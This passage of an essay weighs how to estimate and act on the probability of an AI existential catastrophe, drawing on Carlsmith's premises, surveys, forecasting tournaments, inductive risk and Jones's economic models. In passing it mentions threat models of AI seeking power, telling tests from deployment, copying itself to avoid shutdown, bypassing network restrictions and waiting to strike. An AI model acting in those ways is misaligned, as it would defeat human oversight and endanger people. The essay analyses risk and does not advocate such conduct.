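| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

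The condition in the second column is easy to forget. The 65% probability of a trillion dollars of damage applies only to a world where people want these systems and safe ones are much harder to build. Someone who forgets this will estimate the probability for the present world instead, and the product of the probabilities will be too low.

Splitting an argument into more premises also tends to lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to say they are 95% sure of anything. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%, so an author can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it more finely. Carlsmith checked for this by regrouping his argument into three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that the check was weak, since he was used to his original numbers. He would add a percentage point or two because disaster could also happen without all six premises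 being true. But he also saw reasons the estimate might be too high. He suspected that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and that he talked mostly to people who shared his worry.

By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he used low and high probabilities for the steps in the chain, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood, so the product of 5.1% looks much more certain than his estimates were.

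The chain does let people revise one premise at a time. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has nearly settled the first two premises, and gives each 95%, gets an overall probability of 8.9% without changing any view about alignment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims to compare with the evidence, including the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Researchers can test that claim long before a disaster. This is an advantage over a single overall guess when the hypothesis as a whole can't be tested.

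Carlsmith's figure covers every AI system until 2070, while the developer in the worked example needs a probability for one system. If fifty similar deployments contributed equally to a 5% risk, each would carry about 0.1%, and deploying one would have an expected value of about +9. If nearly all the risk came from the first superintelligent system, its developer would face almost the whole 5%, for an expected value of about −40. The same forecast can therefore support either deploying or not deploying, depending on how the risk is divided among systems.

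### Reasoning from a theory

A starting probability for a disaster can be credible even if there are no past cases of that disaster. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact end a civilisation, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can estimate how often one might. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between an impact's size and its frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin the world's agriculture.

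The Center for AI Policy, which advocates AI regulation, gives the example of Mount St. Helens. Geologists were reasonably confident that the volcano was about to erupt for the first time in over a century. They had no statistics on reawakening volcanoes, but they did have a good understanding of volcanoes.

Most catastrophe hypotheses rest on the theory that a capable planner with almost any goal has reason to gather power. According to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares regards human extinction as the most likely outcome. Carlsmith started from much the same theory and arrived at 5%. The theory gives a reason to expect power-seeking, but it includes no measured quantity like the frequency of small asteroids. It doesn't specify how often training produces systems with long-term goals, how strongly those systems would seek power,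 or how often people would catch them, so anyone who derives a probability from it has to guess these.

### Asking experts and forecasters

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. In 2023 it asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

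AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent, severe weakening of humanity. Their median estimate was 10%, double that of the previous survey, while the mean barely changed, at 18%. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached took part, so a change in who replied could explain some of these results.

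Other recent figures sound comparable but measure different things:

| Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,770 American adults, October 2025 | How likely it is that AI would destroy humanity | 53% of them said somewhat or very likely |
| The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | The 2023 question, with a note about AI development going on "unimpeded" | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
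| More than 270 AI experts, 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% chance |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI killing roughly a billion people | Under 0.5% by 2030, under 5% by 2050 |

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the American figure from a YouGov poll. The 53% is a share of people, not the chance they gave of extinction. Respondents may have had different probabilities in mind for "somewhat likely", some as low as 15%. The Harvard audience was self-selected. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the 270 experts' estimate, which comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The financial condition in that estimate is a low bar for a catastrophe, since by Carlsmith's figures Hurricane Katrina alone cost about $160 billion.

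Small changes in a survey question's wording can greatly change the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers gave median dates more than 69 years apart depending on whether they were asked about automating all labour or about machines able to do most human jobs. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the AI Impacts extinction question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underestimate its robustness. Even a perfect survey would establish only what researchers believe, and training models is a different skill from predicting what happens to civilisation.

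Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting things like elections and wars, might do better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of various disasters. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

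The forecasts behind those medians vary widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's AI forecasts into annual risks. With zeros left out, the forecast at the 95th percentile is about half a million times the one at the 5th. The ordinary mean is 0.12% a year, and the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 0.0055%. If the risk stayed constant at those rates until 2100, it would add up to about 9% and 0.4% respectively, so any single figure for what the forecasters think depends on how their forecasts are summarized.

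### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

FRI followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were subject experts. The eleven concerned participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

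Sceptics and concerned participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The gap remained even though the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of the movement had little to do with the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

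Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The crux that would bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their estimates by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

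Individuals expected to learn more than that. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning directly whether AI would cause the catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate that strength with a person who starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe. She sees a 20% chance of an answer that would lower her probability to 6.2%; any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. But the two groups cared about different answers, so evidence that moved one group might not move the other. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power.

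Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. Their disagreement was largely about which reference class to use. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what more intelligent species have done to others.

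The participants were few, and FRI chose them because they disagreed, so their medians are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The study is stronger evidence that careful people can spend weeks on the same arguments and keep their priors. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), presents the project as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

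Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard all such numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with a suitable reference class, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these exists for extinction by AI. They therefore consider the estimates to be feelings expressed as numbers. They make an exception for forecasts about nearer and better-defined outcomes, such as AI's economic effects. They say in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted on AI as Normal Technology in autumn 2026, that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of two years earlier.

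Nobody could score a forecast of extinction after the event, but their argument about track records also applies to forecasts that can be scored. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and a second is identical except that she never says less than 1%. She will call a one-in-a-million risk 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way of grading forecasts, an examiner would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing the perfect forecaster score better. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion. So even an excellent record on elections cannot show whether someone's 1% should have been one in a million. That difference changes the decision in the worked example, where deploying has an expected value of −0.1 at 1% and almost +10 at one in a million.

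Tetlock and others are trying to work around part of this problem. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast a range of losses from AI, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can score the forecasts of smaller losses, and Harford thinks we may learn something about larger losses from these smaller ones. That depends on large disasters having the same causes as small ones. People who expect a dangerous AI to wait for a good opportunity before causing harm would deny this.

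A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a difficulty that I find at least as serious as theirs.

If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, people would try to deflect it, so a forecast of impact that allows for the attempt is lower than one that does not. It would be absurd to cancel the attempt because that forecast was low. Forecasts about AI rarely specify how much precaution they assume. When those three concerned participants lowered their estimates because policymakers had begun to pay attention, they were counting on precautions that no one had taken yet. The developer needs the probability of catastrophe if it deploys, and an overall forecast for the century is a poor substitute.

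Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that governments owe people an explanation when they restrict what those people can do, and that "a forecaster guessed 10%" is a bad one. They don't object to companies using forecasts privately, so on their view the developer may still use one.

The usual reply is that a developer who refuses to give a number still has to decide whether to deploy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials. It argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. In the worked example, deploying has an expected value of −0.1 if the probability of disaster is 1%, and +0.9 if it is 0.9%. A developer who cares about expected value and still deploys is acting as if the probability were below about 1%, even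 if nobody has written that down.

The reply is a good argument against ignoring the risk altogether, but it does not make anyone's estimate of 10% more reliable. A choice shows only whether the chooser's probability is above or below some threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. Another commenter asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They would need some estimate of their own to support the claim.

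### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose the developer's safety team reports that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure is the probability of catastrophe if the team's argument is sound. The argument might contain an unnoticed mistake.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. A catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with it flawed, and these cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

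P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying that to each term gives the formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues look separately at the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. Say the developer is 90% sure of the theory that behaviour in tests carries over to real use, 90% sure that these particular tests fit this system if the theory is right, and 99% sure of the arithmetic. The probability that the argument is sound is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 80%. The developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the argument is flawed.

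P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02008

The risk is about 2%, two hundred times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. At that risk, deploying is worth about −10, compared with about +9.9 on the team's figure. Lowering the team's figure from one in ten thousand to one in a million would barely change the risk estimate, whereas finding out whether the tests carry over to real use would change it a lot.

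An 80% chance of soundness would be a harsh estimate for established science. Ord and colleagues, who developed the formula with particle colliders in mind, cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. A second argument helps if it could fail only for reasons separate from the first. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is only 4%. Two sets of tests that a model can recognise as tests are not independent in this sense.

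The same doubt applies to arguments for doom. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes catastrophe 95% likely. Someone who gives it a 60% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, should put the risk at 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 59%. If the argument has only a 30% chance of being sound, the result is 32%. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones. A long chain of reasoning about minds that nobody has built deserves plenty of doubt, so it is hard to see how such an argument alone could justify near-certainty. It is just as hard to see how an untested safety argument could justify an estimate of one in a million.

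Both calculations still depend on a prior. The 10% and the 5% used if the argument is flawed are roughly what the person would have believed without the argument, and they came from one of the methods above. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

### Holding a range

A developer may still not believe any single number. She may think the available reasons rule out a risk below 0.1% or above 20% but don't favour any figure in between. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. They represent the belief as a set of probabilities and apply Bayes' rule to each one. If the evidence is weak, a wide range stays wide. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 turns her range into 0.15% to 27%, and a good record with a ratio of 0.3 would turn the original range into 0.03% to 7%.

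Someone who holds a range of probabilities, such as 0.1% to 20%, declines to say how likely each value in it is to be right. Thinking that 0.1% and 20% are equally likely to be right would instead give a single probability of about 10%, which could go straight into an expected value calculation. The distinction matters when forecasters report one number for a spread of possibilities. If someone finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30% equally plausible, the mean is about 8% and the median is 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that standard scoring rules reward reporting the mean, though the median may be closer to what people intuitively regard as their true belief.

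A range can also be too wide to be useful. If she allows every probability between 0 and 100%, any evidence short of proof leaves her with the same range, so she can't learn from it. She needs reasons to exclude some probabilities, and the ends of the narrower range are open to the same objections as a single number. For example, she would have to explain why one end is 0.1% and not 0.05%.

The developer can sometimes decide without knowing where in the range the true probability lies. If the range is 2% to 20%, deploying has an expected value between −10 and −192, so she can decide against it. One of the sceptics in FRI's study reasoned this way, saying that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. If the range is 0.1% to 20%, the expected value runs from about +9 to −192, and the range alone does not settle the decision. She then needs either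 a rule for choosing with a range of probabilities or a reason to exclude the low end. Arguing over whether the high end should be 20% or 50% will not help her.

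## Unequal costs of error and the probability that justifies action

If a developer estimates the risk at between 0.1% and 20%, some people will correctly say that nobody has proved the system dangerous, and others that nobody has proved it safe. They disagree about who has to supply the proof, and the answer depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

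### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how strong the evidence must be to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. We need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

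A developer who deploys a system acts on the claim that it is safe, which is more like the claim about the drug, so by Rudner's standard she needs strong evidence for it. Someone who demands proof of danger before taking any precaution requires strong evidence that the system is dangerous but little evidence that it is safe. That would make sense if a false alarm did more harm than a missed disaster, but this person has to argue that it does, and appeals to scientific rigour don't show it. People who demand proof of safety also have to compare the harms of the two errors, because withholding a system that would help to cure many diseases could be a serious mistake too.

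Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. Whether the rest of the lot is safe enough to use depends on whether it is going to children or to pet monkeys, but the hypothesis that the lot is free of virus doesn't specify who will receive it. A scientist therefore can't set one standard of proof for every possible use of a result. Jeffrey suggested that scientists instead report how probable the hypothesis is, so that decision-makers can combine the probability with the stakes.

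On this view, taking precautions doesn't require proof that an AI system would escape control. A 2% chance that the system has dangerous aims might be acceptable for a week of tests on an isolated computer but not for a public release. Even a very low probability can justify action. Jeffrey's example is Socrates, who urged people to inquire even if they doubted that inquiry leads to knowledge. Jeffrey gave knowledge a value of 1,000 and calculated that inquiry would be rational even if its chance of success were as low as 0.001.

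Rudner had expected this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires a value judgement. That seems hasty, since a scientist can report 2% while remaining unsure of it. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 by looking at choices that scientists make before they calculate anything. In research on dioxins, for example, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Somebody had to decide how to count the doubtful slides, at the risk of either raising a false alarm or missing a cause of cancer. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that values enter even the part of science that philosophers had tried to reserve for reason and evidence.

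People who evaluate AI make similar choices. When an agent bypasses a network restriction, an evaluator has to decide whether to record it as scheming or clumsiness, and the estimate of risk may depend on how she classifies a few dozen such cases. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* extends Rudner's conclusion to scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to report their results. An adviser who believes the risk is 1.4%, but can only call it "low" or "moderate", has to consider which label would do more harm if it misled someone.

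High stakes do not justify exaggerating a probability. If, to be cautious, an evaluator counts every doubtful case as scheming, and the developer then multiplies the resulting probability by a loss of 1,000, they have counted the loss twice. The evaluator would do better to report the estimate under each way of counting the doubtful cases.

### The threshold probability

Jeffrey's approach leaves the developer with a calculation. Call the probability of catastrophe p, the benefit of a safe deployment B, and the loss from a catastrophic one L. The expected value of deploying is:

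(1 − p) × B − p × L

Not deploying is worth 0. The two are equal when p × L = (1 − p) × B. Solving for p gives the threshold probability, above which precaution has the higher expected value:

threshold = B / (B + L)

In the worked example, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. If a safe system were worth 500, the threshold would be 500/1,500, or one third. The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to loss, so nobody has to say what a unit is worth in money or lives.

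Taking precautions against a 1% chance of catastrophe doesn't require the developer to believe that it will happen. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) gives the example of a doctor treating a patient with moderate acne. One drug will relieve the acne without curing it. The other has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug would probably turn out better, but the doctor should prescribe the first.

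The benefit and the loss both have to be measured against what would happen otherwise, and they depend on whose gains and losses count.

| Situation | Benefit given up | Loss risked | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| A safe system is worth 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| An existing model would provide 6 anyway | 4 | 1,006 | 0.4% |
| The developer counts only a tenth of the loss | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

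Irving thinks society could keep learning to use existing models for years. If so, a new model adds less than its full value, and a smaller risk justifies holding it back. A company that counts only the losses its own staff and shareholders would suffer will tolerate much more risk than everyone else should.

The threshold of 1%, or odds of about 1 to 100, also determines how much evidence, short of proof, would change the decision. Someone who starts at 0.1%, or 1 to 999, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 before holding back is worthwhile. The invented ratio of 1.5 for the incidents of 2026 is far too low. Someone who starts at 5% needs evidence of safety with a ratio below about 0.19 before deploying. The more reassuring interpretation of AI's good record had a ratio of 0.3, which isn't low enough.

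Most precautions are less drastic than never deploying. A measure that removes a share r of the risk, at a cost of C, is worth taking if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose the developer can buy tests that would catch a fifth of catastrophic systems, and that she would scrap any system they caught. If the probability of catastrophe is 5%, the tests are worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 10, so she should buy them at any price below that. If the probability is 0.1%, they are worth only 0.2.

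A safety measure can be worth taking without making deployment worthwhile. At 5%, deploying with these tests has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000, or −30.5, before subtracting the cost of the tests. That is better than the −40.5 from deploying without them, but not deploying would be better still.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

The economist Charles Jones (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, using estimates of what people's lives and incomes are worth to them. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but might also kill everyone. He gives death a value of zero, so people killed by AI lose the rest of the lives they would have had. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes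 in a year.

In the simplest version, society chooses how long to use the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times annual consumption. A year of life starts out worth 6 times annual consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer because they value extra money less and staying alive more.

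How quickly the ratio rises depends on how much people gain from extra consumption. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Consumption then has to grow about 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at this risk is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so society should accept about a 33% risk of extinction.

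Economists often assume that the gains from consumption shrink faster than this. They measure the rate with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before, so no amount of wealth can raise well-being above a certain ceiling. Society should then use the AI for about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the acceptable risk is about 2%.

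Jones also analyses a version in which society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. The highest acceptable risks are similar: 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with a coefficient of 2, and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. (In slides from July 2025, Jones summarises the last two as "2% or less", which is too low for a coefficient of 2.)

These limits come from the same threshold formula. The benefit is the value of life with successful AI minus its value without AI, and the loss is the value without AI. The threshold is therefore:

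(value with AI − value without AI) / value with AI

A threshold of 4.9% means growth of 10% a year makes life only about 5% more valuable than ordinary growth would, while a threshold of 35% means it makes life about 54% more valuable. People with different thresholds may therefore agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about how much better it is to be extremely rich. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, the threshold would be only 7.1% with a coefficient of 2, and 2.6% with a coefficient of 3.

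The thresholds are much higher if AI also helps people live longer. If it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the thresholds become 29% and 26.5%. They rise because people would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another, and because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Nick Bostrom has since argued for a cut-off as high as 97%.

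Jones describes his figures of 1% and 2% for the annual risk from AI as made up, but the choice between them changes his conclusion. At 1%, society should use the AI for 40 years. At 2%, using it is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than 5 times annual consumption. A year of life is already worth 6 times annual consumption, so society should stop at once, even with logarithmic utility.

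The models also simplify the ethics. They treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view could justify more caution. He also notes that poorer people gain more from extra consumption than richer people do, so they might accept more risk. Because extinction would kill both groups, no policy could give each the level of risk it prefers.

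### How much to spend on making AI safer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to reduce the danger.

US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety policies. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. At the same rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income each year could be appropriate if the danger would arrive in the next 10 to 20 years.

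Those figures assume that spending can remove the whole risk, so Jones adds assumptions about how much spending can reduce it. In his main example, the risk is 1% over a decade if nobody spends anything. Half of this risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

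Since all these numbers are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations. He varied the initial risk from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, the effectiveness of spending from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years. In 65% of the simulations it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1%. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

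In the other large group of simulations, about 33% of them, the best amount was nothing. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones gives an approximate condition for spending nothing:

effectiveness × years available × value of the removable risk < 1

Effectiveness here means the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and the value of the removable risk is measured in years of GDP. Jones values an average person's remaining life after the decade at about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk to that life is worth 120 × 0.005, or 0.6. The left side of the condition is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing. Society should also spend nothing if the risk is 1% but spending is only a fifth as effective, which gives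 0.6. With the other values unchanged, the break-even risk is about a third of 1%.

The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, some of which he had little evidence for, so it is not the probability that society should spend 1% of GDP. At the end of his slides, Jones asks what evidence there is that safety spending works. This is also hard to answer when the risks can't be tested in advance. Someone convinced that no safety research will help should spend nothing on it, however likely she thinks a catastrophe is, and put her money into preventing deployment instead.

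Jones supports his estimate with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This shows that people will accept large costs to avoid death, but it doesn't show that they chose the right amount, and Jones doesn't claim that they did.

Jones also thinks AI companies have too little incentive to spend on safety. In the interview with Gilson, he described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off. Each company reasons that its rivals will race anyway, and that it might be safer than they are, so it races too. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

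### Enormous losses and tiny probabilities

The threshold B / (B + L) approaches zero as the loss L grows. If the benefit B is 10 and the loss is a trillion, a chance of one in a hundred billion is enough to stop deployment. One objection is that, under this rule, anyone could block any technology by describing a bad enough disaster.

In 2007 Yudkowsky named an extreme case of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a vast number of people. You are almost certain he is lying, but he can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh your doubt, so a simple expected value calculation favors paying. If you acted on that calculation, anyone else could take your money the same way.

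The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Rendall reviews why infinite values are useless for making decisions. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up believing in God, and any positive fraction of infinity is infinite, so going out for the hamburger has infinite expected value too. There might also be a jealous god who sends Pascal's followers to hell.

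A similar dispute arose in climate economics. In 2009 Martin Weitzman warned of a small chance of 10 or even 20 degrees of warming, and argued that such an outcome could dominate a cost-benefit analysis. His "dismal theorem" concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which probabilities fall slowly as outcomes get worse.

Suppose a loss of 1,000 has a probability of 1%, and each time the loss doubles, its probability halves. A loss of 2,000 then has a probability of 0.5%, a loss of 4,000 a probability of 0.25%, and so on. Each loss adds 10 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell to a quarter each time, the losses would add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total would never exceed 20. It is hard to tell which pattern is right when nobody has observed the extreme cases.

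Rendall describes the reply by another economist, William Nordhaus, who thought Weitzman's catastrophe would require an unlikely combination of a climate that reacts unusually strongly to greenhouse gases, unusually severe damage from warming, and experts and politicians complacent enough to ignore the warning signs. Nordhaus also warned that people who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about all the other infinitely bad things that might happen.

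The point about complacency is less reassuring for AI because it relies on people seeing danger signs and responding in time, which defenders of the one-try argument doubt. Rendall's own answer to the theorem applies more widely. He thinks Weitzman meant that the loss could be enormous, not literally infinite. In the example above, if no loss can exceed 128,000, the calculation stops after eight steps with an expected loss of 80. Probabilities matter again once the loss is finite. Cutting emissions could conceivably cause a depression that leads to nuclear war, but Rendall considers a lasting catastrophe much more likely if emissions stay high, so cutting them is still the better choice.

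Giving weight to future people can also introduce infinite values. In one version of Jones's first model, AI makes consumption infinite, and Jones varies how much weight society gives to future people. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as that weight increases, because extinction would forfeit an endless future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%. Caring more about the future can therefore support extreme caution or recklessness, depending on whether AI makes people live longer.

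### Limiting the price of precaution

Even a finite loss can seem to justify spending almost everything to prevent it. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) asks why people who take extinction seriously should ever stop spending money to prevent it. They could always investigate the danger a little further, and every other use of the money looks unimportant compared with humanity's survival.

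Jones's second model can produce this result. In his main example, society should spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. If the future were worth a thousand times as much and everything else stayed the same, his equation would give about 77%, and if it were worth a million times as much, more than 98%. Society would then be giving up nearly all its income to reduce a 1% risk to about 0.5%.

Some people try to avoid this by ignoring any probability below a certain level. Munthe objects that the level is arbitrary, and that people who worry about extinction already think a very uncertain danger can matter. Munthe and Olle Häggström, who has written about existential risks, have also discussed the philosopher's problem. Häggström rejects the comparison with Pascal, saying that the evidence for such risks is better than the evidence for hell and that he wants only moderate efforts to study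 them. Munthe replies that Häggström still has to explain why moderate efforts are enough.

Munthe suggests that people stop adding precaution when they reach an option that is "good enough". Ten options might range from using a technology immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the sixth provides enough information for a responsible decision, choosing an earlier one is reckless, and choosing a later one is much harder to justify. The standard for "good enough" can't depend on how much is at stake, or the risk of extinction would again require unlimited precaution. Munthe admits that he hasn't worked out what the standard should be.

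Munthe slightly prefers the more practical solution of setting limits before starting. People hesitate to begin expensive projects with no clear end, and once they have begun, they keep finding reasons to continue. Agreeing on an end point in advance helps with both problems. For a precaution, the end point could be an exit condition, a finding or event after which people will lift the precaution. Munthe accepts that the limits will be somewhat arbitrary, since they only have to work reasonably well.

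Rendall would limit extreme precaution to a few dangers with well-understood causes. For most actions, we can invent a story in which acting leads to disaster and an equally plausible one in which not acting does. Climate change is different because there is good evidence that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. AI meets this test only partly, since no comparable measurements support the theory that capable systems seek power. Holding back on AI could also be dangerous if it let less careful developers take the lead, which is a more serious possibility than emissions cuts causing a nuclear war.

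### Is precaution about AI a Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging works by making the loss so large that its probability hardly matters. The probabilities people give for AI are usually high enough for more ordinary losses to justify precaution. If the probability is 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023, precaution is better when the loss is more than 19 times the benefit. If it is 0.12%, the final median of the sceptics in FRI's study, the loss must be more than about 830 times the benefit. A loss can reach either threshold without counting trillions of future people. These probabilities cover all AI until 2100, so a developer would need to adjust them for her own system.

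Jones's spending model also counts only people alive today, and it values their lives at figures governments already use for other safety decisions. It supports heavy spending if the risk is 1% over a decade, but none against the same disaster at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, which is below the break-even risk of about a third of 1%. Someone who believes the sceptics can therefore use Jones's model to reject the spending, whereas the mugger's victim can't justify refusing by assigning a lower probability.

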